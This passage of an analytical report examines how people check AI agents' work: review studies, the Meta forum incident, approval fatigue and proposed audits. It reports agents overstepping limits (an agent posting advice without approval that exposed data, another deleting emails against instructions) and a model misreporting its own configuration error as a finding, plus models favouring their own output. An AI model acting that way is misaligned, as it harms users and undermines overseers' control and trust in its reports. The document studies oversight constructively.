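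Human reviewers also make kinds of comments that AI reviewers rarely make. In Zhong and colleagues' data, over 95% of AI comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments asked a question to understand the change, such as why the author had removed something. The share was 17% for agent-written code. Reviewers often discover that the author solved the wrong problem by asking such questions, so they may be useful even when the author is an agent.

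### How reviewers judge plausible code

Zhong and colleagues found that conversations begun by human reviewers had 11.8% more exchanges on agent-written code than on human-written code, where the average was 1.76. Part of the increase comes from agents replying whether or not they have anything useful to add. In one example, a reviewer asked for part of a change to go into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said it couldn't, and the conversation ran to 16 turns. The count doesn't include the time reviewers spent reading the code, which is probably the larger burden.

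*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries to find out what reviewers look for. About half of them had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. The survey asked each person the same questions about human-written and AI-written code.

| Respondents who... | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| have high or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
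| approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| block a change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents most often complained that AI-written code ignored the project's context. They also described code that looked clean but contained subtle errors, and tests that were as unreliable as the code. When reviewing a person's code, they often relied on the author's record and knowledge of that part of the system. An agent's pull request lacks that assurance even when it is polished, so they said they worked through the logic themselves.

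*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the survey, reports the largest gap for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). If the tests passed, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept a colleague's refactoring without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept an AI's. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true effect of authorship may be smaller.

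These are also accounts of what people believe they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The rising approval rates in Yu and colleagues' data also fit badly with the idea that developers are especially suspicious of AI code. Reviewers may well be suspicious in principle and still approve a change because it looks fine and the tests pass.

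### Review overload in open-source projects

Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and reading code carefully takes time. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) takes its title from maintainers' complaints that low-quality AI output, or slop, is overwhelming them as a flood of requests overwhelms a server. The study compared activity in 294 repositories with an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and found about 520 extra pull requests a week, or roughly 27,000 over a year.

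That is a small average increase, fewer than two extra requests per project per week, though a few projects may have received far more. The drop in the share merged may matter more. People who contributed only once sent 5.8% more requests than expected, and the share merged was 18.2% lower than expected. Maintainers therefore handled about 22% more of these requests than expected for each one they merged. Regular contributors also sent more requests, and maintainers merged a smaller share of them.

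In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. One respondent objected to a tool that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Before AI, a large change usually took longer to write than to read, which discouraged careless submissions. Verschelde, who helps maintain the game engine Godot, called AI slop pull requests "increasingly draining and demoralizing" in a post cited by *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026).

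The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had this problem with bug reports. Anyone can report a security flaw, and maintainers have to investigate even doubtful reports because a real flaw could affect many users. The project also paid rewards for genuine flaws, so someone with no understanding of the code could submit a chatbot's guess and hope for money. Reputation points had created a similar incentive on Stack Overflow. In January 2026, The Register reported that curl was ending the rewards to stop AI slop.

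Ending the rewards discourages careless reports, but it also gives skilled researchers less reason to look for real flaws. An AI-assisted report saves the maintainers work if the reporter has confirmed the flaw; otherwise, the maintainers have to check it themselves.

Many projects try to write that distinction into their rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most popular repositories. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Reviewers also have informal rules. In the survey, 65% put off reviewing AI-written requests that had vague, generic descriptions. If they suspected a newcomer of sending unchecked AI work, 56% wanted the newcomer to show that they understood the change before getting a review, and only 13% would close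 the request outright.

Adding an AI reviewer, another possible remedy, may increase maintainers' work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used difference-in-differences to study projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 2025. Maintainers processed human-written pull requests faster, but the number of pull requests jumped and maintainers' total workload rose. Over time, people submitted fewer pull requests while bots kept submitting more, and the bots' pull requests took longer to review and merge.

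Fewer human contributors would eventually mean fewer reviewers, since people usually learn to review a project by contributing to it and having others correct their work. Some survey respondents had already stopped writing long, educational comments on requests that looked like raw AI output. This saves time when no one behind the request is trying to learn, but a beginner who relied on AI may get a checklist instead of an explanation, and so be less likely to learn to review other people's code.

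## AI advice inside companies: the Meta forum incident and asking colleagues

When an agent writes code, the change usually goes into a pull request, where a colleague can stop it before it reaches users. Technical advice inside a company has no such built-in step, so an employee can ask a question, get a reply and try it before anyone else checks it. Colleagues can object to a bad reply, as people do on a question site, but only a handful of them may understand the system involved, and nobody outside the company can see the reply.

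AI can weaken this checking in two ways. Employees who ask their colleagues a question may get an unchecked AI answer, which led to a security incident at Meta in March 2026. They may also stop asking each other and ask AI in private.

### The incident at Meta

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. Only the engineer was supposed to see the result, but the agent posted it on the forum as a reply without approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could open company and user data that they had no permission to see. The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report, and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added the company's account.

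Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal severity scale for security problems, but a Meta spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made data public. Both assurances appear to come from Meta.

The data became accessible because a person acted on the agent's reply. Meta says the agent did nothing except reply, and in The Information's account, too, the step it took without approval was posting on the forum. Some accounts get the cause wrong, including SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error*, which claims that the agent bypassed the controls on who can see which data.

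Agents have done damage more directly in other cases. The Decoder reports that one deleted emails belonging to a head of AI safety at Meta despite clear instructions not to. That agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that act on a user's behalf, and Meta described the forum agent as similar. The Decoder also reports that agents' code changes contributed to a 13-hour outage of an Amazon Web Services tool. A company can prevent some such accidents by limiting what its agents can change. But as a security executive points out in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the agent on Meta's forum needed only the ability to post and a reader who trusted it to cause harm.

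Reports differ on who followed the advice. TechCrunch says it was the employee who had asked the question. The Verge says only "an employee", and The Decoder says "a second employee", which could mean the asker or someone else. The asker would have been poorly placed to judge the advice, having needed to ask in the first place. If it was someone else, the public post misled a person who hadn't asked.

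Sources also differ on smaller details. ITPro says the exposure lasted more than two hours rather than slightly less. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* dates the incident to 18 March, but that is probably when the news broke. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) shows that The Verge's report was out by 19 March, and that report says the incident happened the week before.

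### Meta's defence

Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the employee dealing with the agent knew it was a bot, citing a disclaimer in the reply's footer and the employee's own response in the thread. Clayton also said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the problem by knowing better or doing "other checks". According to The Verge's summary of Meta's position, a human could have given the same bad advice.

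That last point is true, and Stack Overflow members gave each other insecure advice for years. But The Verge points out that a person might have tested the idea further before sharing it. A person also has to decide whether an answer is good enough to post. Nobody made that decision about the agent's reply, and it is not clear that the engineer intended to share it.

The disclaimer is a weaker defence than it seems because it could warn readers that an agent had written the reply, but not show whether anyone had checked it. An employee could see the warning and still assume that the engineer who ran the agent had read the reply first.

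Clayton is probably right that a further check would have prevented the exposure. But relying on that check makes the person who needed help the last, and possibly the only, protection against a bad answer. Peer correction exists largely because people who need help often can't tell whether advice is right.

### Which checks were missing

Several ordinary checks could have caught the advice before it did harm, but only some of them are known to have been absent.

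| Check | What is known |
|---|---|
| The engineer reads the reply and decides whether to post it | Absent |
| A label warns readers that a bot wrote the reply | Present |
| Someone else on the forum objects | Unknown |
| The person following the advice tests it or asks an expert | Absent or inadequate, judging by Meta's statement |
| A second person approves the change | Unknown |
| Software blocks changes that expose sensitive data | Unknown, but nothing blocked this one |

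The clearest omission is approval before publication, which Stack Exchange's Answer Assistant required. But the engineer may have consulted the agent because they didn't know the answer either, so they could have approved the same mistake.

Other people on the forum could have corrected the reply in time only if they read it before someone acted on it. On Stack Overflow, a warning within a day of a bad answer was quick. If the employee at Meta followed the advice within minutes, even attentive readers would have been too slow. But the change could have waited for a second person to approve it, and that person could have caught the mistake whether the advice came from an agent, a colleague or an old document.

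The incident can't show how often AI advice goes wrong inside companies. Meta's staff may follow thousands of AI answers a week without trouble. Bad advice from people may also cause Sev 1 incidents, but these are less likely to make the news because they don't involve AI. A fair comparison would require knowing how often employees followed each kind of advice and how often it caused harm.

The Meta employee asked colleagues, and one of them gave the question to an AI agent, so the incident doesn't show that employees had stopped consulting each other. The evidence on whether people ask colleagues less often comes from surveys, an experiment and records of office software.

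### What employees say about asking colleagues

Many employees say they now ask AI things they used to ask each other. BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in the United States. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 83% said AI takes the place of a teammate when they need quick information, and 20% said they habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues. Another question found that 49% thought teammates come to them less often because they ask AI first. This last figure is partly guesswork, since people can notice that they get fewer questions but may not know whether their teammates are asking AI instead.

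The same article quotes a manager at a building materials company who told the researcher Zach Mercurio, "No one really asks me anything anymore. They just ask Copilot [Microsoft's AI assistant]." The manager worried about feeling useless, but the company also loses a way to catch mistakes, because someone who answers questions all day learns what colleagues misunderstand and can correct them before they act.

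The survey also linked asking AI to weaker teams. Werdmuller (2026), in *AI can weaken relationships between people*, describes trust and coordination falling by at least 20% when people turn to AI instead of a colleague, but quotes the researchers' more careful wording that both "seemed to erode" the more people did this. A survey of this kind can't establish which came first, because people who already distrust their teammates have a good reason to ask a chatbot.

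Asking for a second opinion is closer to peer correction than asking for quick information, because the person asking usually has an answer already and wants it checked. In a survey of more than 22,000 employees in ten regions by MyIQ, a company that sells intelligence tests and cognitive training, 59% said they ask colleagues for second opinions less often than before they used AI. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* also reports that 74% of regular AI users take questions to a chatbot that they would once have asked a colleague. These figures are based on people's recollections of their own habits, and the survey did not record how many second opinions they sought before or after they started using AI.

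Other surveys are more favourable. Gensler, which designs offices, polled 16,400 office workers in 16 countries. According to Insurance Business' *Can AI really break down workplace connections?*, the 30% who used AI most, both at work and at home, spent less time working alone and had stronger team relationships than their peers. *New employee Copilot usage* (Vorvoreanu, Graham and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 125 Microsoft interns, more frequent Copilot users felt better integrated at work. Neither result shows that AI caused the difference, because keen, sociable employees may adopt new tools sooner.

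These findings can all be true because feeling close to a team is different from asking it technical questions. An employee could get on better with colleagues because neither side has to deal with routine requests. Peer correction depends on whether people still show each other work that might be wrong.

### An experiment on seeking feedback after using AI

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how using AI affects people's willingness to involve a colleague afterwards. The team recruited 248 knowledge workers in the United States, 17% of them in software development. All used AI at work at least a few times a week, and the team screened out people who distrusted it.

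Each participant read ten short scenarios about preparing a presentation due that day. In eight, they had used AI for part of the work, and in the other two they had not. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. The team averaged these three ratings to measure help-seeking. After the team dropped a few ratings made implausibly fast, 2,444 remained.

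Help-seeking was 0.24 points lower in the scenarios with AI. The size of the drop depended on the task:

| Task | Change in help-seeking with AI |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming ideas | −0.41* |
| Getting feedback on the work itself | −0.26* |
| Getting reassurance about one's own view | −0.17 |
| Searching for information | −0.12 |

An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level. Brainstorming had the largest drop, and some participants explained that they expected better ideas from AI than from coworkers. Chow and colleagues suggest that people also struggle to tell when AI's ideas are good enough, because polished suggestions can look complete even when they contain nothing unexpected.

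The drop for feedback on the work itself matters more for catching errors. A quarter of a point is modest on this scale, and the average rating stayed well above the midpoint of 3 for every type of task, so participants still leaned towards involving a colleague. But the study measured intentions, with an imaginary deadline and colleague, and people who say they would seek feedback may not do so under a real deadline. Participants also spent a median of 37 seconds reading and rating the scenarios, which is little time to imagine a real working relationship.

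The result for searching can be reconciled with the survey in which 83% said AI replaces a teammate for quick information, because the experiment did not test whether people ask AI instead of a colleague in the first place. In the scenarios without AI, the worker had already looked for the information by other means, and the question was whether they would then involve a colleague. Participants were also least keen to involve colleagues in searches, with or without AI, so there was less help-seeking for AI to reduce.

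Two features of the AI made no detectable difference to participants' overall willingness to involve a colleague: whether it had done the whole task or only assisted them, and whether it was a general tool or one with access to the company's documents and past projects. The second result is mildly reassuring for companies that build tools with such access, though people may rely on them more after seeing them answer questions about the company's own systems.

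The researchers also conclude that relationships with colleagues are more vulnerable among junior staff than among managers. Junior staff scored about half a point lower than managers on help-seeking. But that comparison used only the scenarios with AI, so it can't show whether AI reduced junior staff's help-seeking more or whether they were less inclined to ask anyway. Only 21 participants were managers.

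### When colleagues can see the AI conversation

The most useful finding for employers is that help-seeking was 0.31 points lower in scenarios where the worker used AI privately than in those where they used it in a shared workspace and colleagues could read the conversation. Each type made up half of the AI scenarios. Given the average drop of 0.24 points, this suggests that private use reduced help-seeking by about 0.39 points compared with no AI, and shared use by only about 0.09.

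Participants gave several reasons. A colleague who could read the conversation already had the background, so participants didn't have to explain the problem from scratch. The conversation also showed that they had tried to solve it alone. And they didn't have to admit to using AI, because their colleagues already knew.

Shared conversations could also let colleagues correct errors without being asked. If a programmer asks an AI in a team channel how to reset a database, a colleague might notice that the suggested command would delete customer records. Chow and colleagues did not test this, since they asked about seeking help, not spotting errors.

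The Meta incident is a warning against relying on visibility alone. Other employees could read the agent's reply on the forum, and someone still followed its advice. Visibility makes a mistake easier to correct only if someone who understands it sees it in time. In a company where every AI conversation is public, there may be far too many to read, a form of review overload. Chow and colleagues raise a related concern that a worker could tag a colleague into a long exchange and leave them to find the problem.

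Making AI use visible may also hurt an employee's standing with colleagues. Chow and colleagues cite research by Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, in which employees were less willing to recommend a coworker for a project if that person had disclosed using AI, even when the work was equally good. Participants in the experiment were told which workspace they had used, so it can't show how many would choose the shared one. If people who fear looking lazy or incompetent move to private chats, the shared workspace will mostly contain questions they don't mind others seeing, and the questions that most need checking may be missing.

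### Records of who communicates with whom

Records from office software, which do not rely on self-reports, do not show workers withdrawing from each other. Rizzo (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks*, followed more than 12,000 knowledge workers for 13 months while their organisation introduced Copilot in stages, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison with workers who did not yet have the tool.

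Copilot increased the time people spent collaborating and the number of colleagues they interacted with. Their networks also became less clustered, meaning that their contacts were less likely to deal with each other. This is the best evidence against the idea that AI isolates workers. Rizzo's suggested explanation is that people have to interpret AI output, verify it and accept it as legitimate, which may create work for them to do together.

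At the same time, workers concentrated more of their collaboration on colleagues they already had a strong history with. They could do this while meeting more people. In a hypothetical example, someone who used to spend six of ten weekly collaboration hours with three close colleagues might now spend eight of twelve with them and divide the other four among a larger group.

This could make errors more or less likely to be caught. Trusted colleagues may be more willing to point out mistakes, and people may find it easier to show them unfinished work. But close colleagues who work on the same systems may share knowledge gaps that someone from another team would not have. Rizzo's findings are about contact between people and do not show whether they caught more mistakes.

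A second study of office software, *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026), found that communication grew more slowly than individual work. It used records from Microsoft applications at several large international companies. Among people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, actions such as creating content in Word rose by 21.2% and communication actions by 7.1%. Some kinds of communication fell, including reading and organising email.

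If a worker previously took 100 actions of each kind, they would now take about 121 in documents and 107 in communication, so communication would fall from 50% to 47% of the total. This is a small shift towards working alone, and communication still increased overall. The drop in emails read could mean that AI summaries saved time on unimportant messages, or that fewer people noticed an error in a long thread.

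Such comparisons can miss part of AI's effect. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 workers that compared the activity of those given Copilot with that of those who were not. But workers without Copilot could still ask ChatGPT their questions, so the comparison may understate the change.

People may also communicate with more colleagues because AI has broadened their jobs. In an Atlassian survey, heavy AI users were 72% more likely than non-users to report working across departments more. Yet when asked how they spent their time, AI users ranked connecting with colleagues last, while non-users ranked it third. People who work with more departments can still take their technical questions to a chatbot.

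Anthropic's study of its own staff shows how this broadening could affect checking. The company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who estimated that they used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025). *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, which also draws on 53 interviews from the study, describes people working outside their main expertise, such as engineers who normally build server software now building user interfaces. These engineers might once have asked an interface specialist to do the work or explain how. With Claude they can do it themselves, but they are less likely than the specialist to notice mistakes, so they have more need of a colleague to check the work. Anthropic's staff are unusually familiar with AI and work for the company that makes Claude, so other workplaces may differ.

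None of these studies counted the technical questions employees asked each other on internal forums or chat channels, or the wrong answers colleagues corrected there. The 7.1% rise in communication actions could include more questions, meeting arrangements or thank-you notes. There is therefore no equivalent inside companies of Stack Overflow's monthly question counts, although a company with an internal forum could produce one from its own records. The company would need to separate questions from announcements and human replies from agents' replies, then check a sample of wrong answers for whether anyone corrected them before a colleague acted on them.

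## Ways to keep human checks on agent output at work

The simplest way to keep a human check on agents at work is to require a named person to approve the agents' output. But people can approve work without checking it. To check a change properly, an approver needs enough time to read it, enough knowledge to recognise what is wrong, and enough independence from the author to doubt it. They also need the power to refuse the change, which they don't have in practice if a manager overrules every refusal.

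### Why an approver's name is not enough

Suppose a company's agents produce 60 changes a day, and five reviewers each check three. Together they check 15, or a quarter of the changes. If each check takes 40 minutes, each reviewer spends two hours a day on this. Checking all 60 would take 40 hours, or a full eight-hour day from every reviewer. If the company requires a person to approve every change but doesn't give reviewers more time, they must either hold up the other 45 changes each day or approve them after a glance.

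Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person judges the work independently. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, an error gets past both 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer approves whatever the first approved, an error gets past both 20% of the time, the same as with one reviewer. If the second reviewer defers to the first half the time, the rate falls only to 12%.

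Second checks also take scarce time. With 15 checks a day, the company could check 15 changes once or about seven twice. If one change in ten contains an error, single checks catch about 1.2 errors a day and independent double checks about 0.7. Checking twice is worthwhile mainly where a mistake would be unusually harmful, such as in code that handles payments.

The person who can recognize a mistake in an agent's work may not be the person with the power to reject it. A senior manager can stop a release but may not understand the code, while a junior engineer who spots the problem may not dare to delay everyone. The Answer Assistant trial had a similar weakness because it let members approve drafts on subjects they might barely know.

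### How often people approve agents' requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness; a diligent user might approve nearly as many. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off. But when Claude presents a plan for the work, users reject it 39% of the time. People seem more willing to object when asked to make one substantial decision than dozens of small ones.

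Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out whether people notice dangerous commands. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

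Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked (137 of 937), but only about 5% of those it missed (six of 116). They therefore did worse on the commands for which the company most needed them, and adding their judgement to the automated check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

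The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers who trust the automated check can let its agent run longer. Approving a command mid-task also differs from reviewing a finished change. Still, a 13.6% catch rate is low enough that a company should test its own approvers before assuming they do well.

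Anthropic's records of real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the harm and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

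In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Among business customers who adopted the automated check, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests. Keen users may have been more productive anyway, but if an agent's output did rise from 60 changes a day to 75, the five reviewers would cover 20% of it instead of 25%. Interrupting programmers less can therefore add to their colleagues' work.

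### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at the company. According to the newspaper, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes, and he listed new uses of generative AI without established safeguards among the factors behind the outages.

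Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon specifically denied requiring senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

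The internal documents complicate Amazon's account but don't prove that the rule exists. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) cites the Financial Times' report that someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the document before the meeting. Roytburg also cites CNBC's report that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" when engineers changed the most critical parts of the shopping site. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or described a narrower one than the newspaper understood. Either way, Amazon isn't an established example of senior sign-off for other companies to cite.

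Amazon does confirm a different rule at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business. After a disruption in December 2025 that the Financial Times linked to an AI coding tool, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. It blamed the disruption on misconfigured permissions, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. The Stack points out that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents. Those details matter because a colleague who worked on the same task with the same agent would be a much weaker check than someone new to the task.

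Senior sign-off might not have prevented the incident with the wiki either, because the senior engineer would have had to know that the page was out of date. An employee who corrected the page earlier would have protected everyone who later asked the AI about it.

### Which measures have been tested

Companies have several other ways to keep people checking, but few of them have good evidence behind them.

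| Measure | State of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named independent reviewer for risky changes | Partly tested, mostly on human-written code | Experts' time and delays |
| Limits on agent output | Proposed | Fewer changes released |
| Disclosure of AI authorship | Tested, with mixed results | Possible stigma for the author |
| Shared AI answers that colleagues can correct | Tested for willingness to ask for help, not for corrections | Time to read and maintain them |
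| Paid time for answering and reviewing | Proposed | Salaries |
| Random audits | Proposed | More checks as errors get rarer |
| Planted errors | Tested as a measure of how many errors people catch | Preparation and reviewers' time |

The case for a named reviewer rests largely on research from before agents. Rahman and colleagues cite work linking wider review and more participation to better software after release. Those links don't prove that review improved the software, though that is what review is meant to do. In their own survey, 29.3% of respondents said unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. Naming someone responsible for the change may therefore speed up review as well as improve it. But the independent reviewer should not be the person who instructed the agent.

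A company also has to decide which changes are risky. A change that alters who can see customer data, deletes records or handles passwords would obviously count, but a spelling fix on a web page would not. In research that Rahman and colleagues summarise, 17 practitioners helped design a review process that checks riskier changes more thoroughly, and 43 people then answered a survey about it. Their opinions are useful for designing the process but can't show that it catches more errors.

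Limiting agent output would keep the amount of work within what people have time to check. In the earlier example, a limit of 15 changes a day would get everything reviewed, but the company would give up three quarters of its agents' potential output. Limiting only risky changes would reduce output less. A limit on the number of changes would also encourage people to pack more into each one, so the company would need to limit their size too. Rahman and colleagues list controls on the review queue among the safeguards that practitioners proposed, but did not test them.

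Labeling code as AI-written takes little effort, but experiments have had mixed results on whether it makes people more careful. Rahman and colleagues describe a study of 28 students by Tang and others, in which knowing that a model had written the code led participants to do some kinds of checking more thoroughly and improved their performance. The larger experiment by Singh and others found no detectable effect of such a label, but its developers accepted or rejected code, whereas the students repaired it. A label may help someone decide what to test without changing their verdict on code that looks fine. It also lets a company send AI-written changes to a suitable reviewer and measure the error rate of those changes separately.

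Shared records of AI answers would let colleagues correct a mistake once for everyone. Chow and colleagues' experiment suggests that people are also more willing to ask for help when colleagues can already see the AI conversation. But shared records can also spread old mistakes, as Amazon's wiki shows. A person who finds an outdated page may notice its date, whereas an AI tool can repeat the advice in a new, confidently worded answer. Each record therefore needs a maintainer and a visible date for its last check. Sun expects sharing to repair only part of the loss on question sites, because publishing AI answers doesn't provide people to check them.

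Paid time for review addresses that shortage directly. The five reviewers would each need another two hours a day, or ten hours between them, to check 30 changes instead of 15. The company could compare those hours with the time its agents save. It would also have to count reviews toward promotions and pay, because an engineer whose manager counts only released features has good reason to neglect reviewing other people's work. Stack Overflow made a similar mistake by giving points for new answers but none for comments.

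### Tapering review and random audits

A company doesn't have to check an agent as closely in its second year as in its first week. It could reduce the checking in stages as the agent builds up a record, for example like this:

| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each one afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

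Under this schedule, reviewers do the most labor-intensive checking when the agent's record is shortest. A company would want a longer first stage for agents whose mistakes are harder to undo, such as those that can delete customer records.

Arithmetic shows what each stage can detect. If a share *e* of decisions are wrong and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

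1 − (1 − e)^n

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who recognises every wrong one still has a 37% chance of finding no errors in the first 100 decisions. After 500 decisions, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%, which is a good reason to keep reviewing every decision after the first 100.

If 1% of an AI's decisions are wrong, a reviewer who checks a random sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of finding an error. If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors, the chance falls to 22%. A perfect reviewer would need to check about 300 decisions to have a 95% chance. At 50 a week, that would take six weeks, and if the AI made 1,000 decisions a week, about 60 wrong ones would have gone out by then.

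Random audits at a software company work the same way. An auditor picks changes at random from those reviewers have already approved and examines them thoroughly. At 40 minutes each, 50 audits would take about 33 hours and 300 would take 200 hours. Random selection matters if the company wants to know its true error rate, because auditors who pick suspicious changes will find more errors than is typical. A separate audit of the riskiest changes would be better for finding serious faults.

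Tapered review assumes that the agent's future work will resemble its past work, and a new model or a new type of task breaks that assumption. It would be sensible for a company to return to full review whenever it replaces the model or gives the agent wider powers. This is only a proposal, and a company that updates its model often might never reach the final stage of tapering.

People may be able to drop most checks on some work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research group. They removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. On the remaining tasks, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, so people still had to find and fix the mistakes.

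### Planting errors to test the checkers

An audit can find only the errors the auditor recognises. Planting errors avoids this problem because the company already knows what they are. Someone puts a known fault into a change, sends it for review in the usual way, and makes sure the change can't reach users even if the reviewer approves it.

Suppose a company plants 40 errors over three months and reviewers catch 30, or 75%. If they caught 12 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 16 in total (12 ÷ 0.75), so about four got through. This estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could also plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

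The results would show a company what its reviewers still need. If they catch most planted errors in the morning but few after ten reviews, they need more time or shorter queues. If they miss faults in database code at any hour, they need someone who knows databases. If they report a fault but their manager releases the change anyway, they need the power to refuse it.

Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can be used to measure how often people catch mistakes. It doesn't show that people become more careful when they know a request might be a test, since the testers did not know what the researchers were measuring. Reviewing 40 planted errors at 40 minutes each would also take about 27 hours away from real work. Staff may come to resent the programme if they think their employer is trying to trick them. Telling them about it in advance, and using the results to fix workloads rather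 than to punish people, would probably help.

### Can AI reviewers replace colleagues?

An AI reviewer could read all 60 changes a day without giving up other work. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, and it did not get worse as sessions got longer. Inside the company, the check stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Refusing to use AI for a check like that because people should stay in control could easily make the work less safe.

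The check can still fail. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with examples designed to find its weaknesses, and it missed 7% of them, down from 12% before improvements. These examples were unusually difficult, so the miss rate in everyday use could be much lower.

Spotting a destructive command is also a fairly narrow task. A colleague reviewing a finished change has to judge whether it is good work and solves the right problem, and AI reviewers have a worse record at that. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that asked such a model to choose between the model's own solution and an engineer's might therefore discard the better one.

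Better models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce a model's bias towards its own work and sometimes increased it. This bias matters in practice because, in Zhong and colleagues' GitHub data, agents that reviewed agent-written code were nearly always reviewing their own. Using a different company's model for the review should reduce the bias, but two models can still share a gap in knowledge or misread the same vague instruction.

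Models can also present their own mistakes as findings. In the October tests by Hong and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A second reader with the same assumptions could check every calculation and miss the error, while a colleague who asked why so many answers were blank would probably find it.

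An AI reviewer that reads the conversation in which another agent wrote a change may pick up that agent's misunderstanding of the request. To avoid this, a company could give the reviewer only the original request and the finished change. A shared log lets colleagues correct an agent, but every other agent that reads it could also pick up the first agent's mistakes. The company could let people read the full log but give agents only the entries that a person has checked.

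Replacing human reviewers with language models would cause problems besides missed errors. Rahman and colleagues cite interviews by Alami and others, who found that peer review can turn one author's responsibility for code into a shared one, and that this is harder when the reviewer is a language model. An engineer who has reviewed a system is also better prepared to repair it when it breaks.

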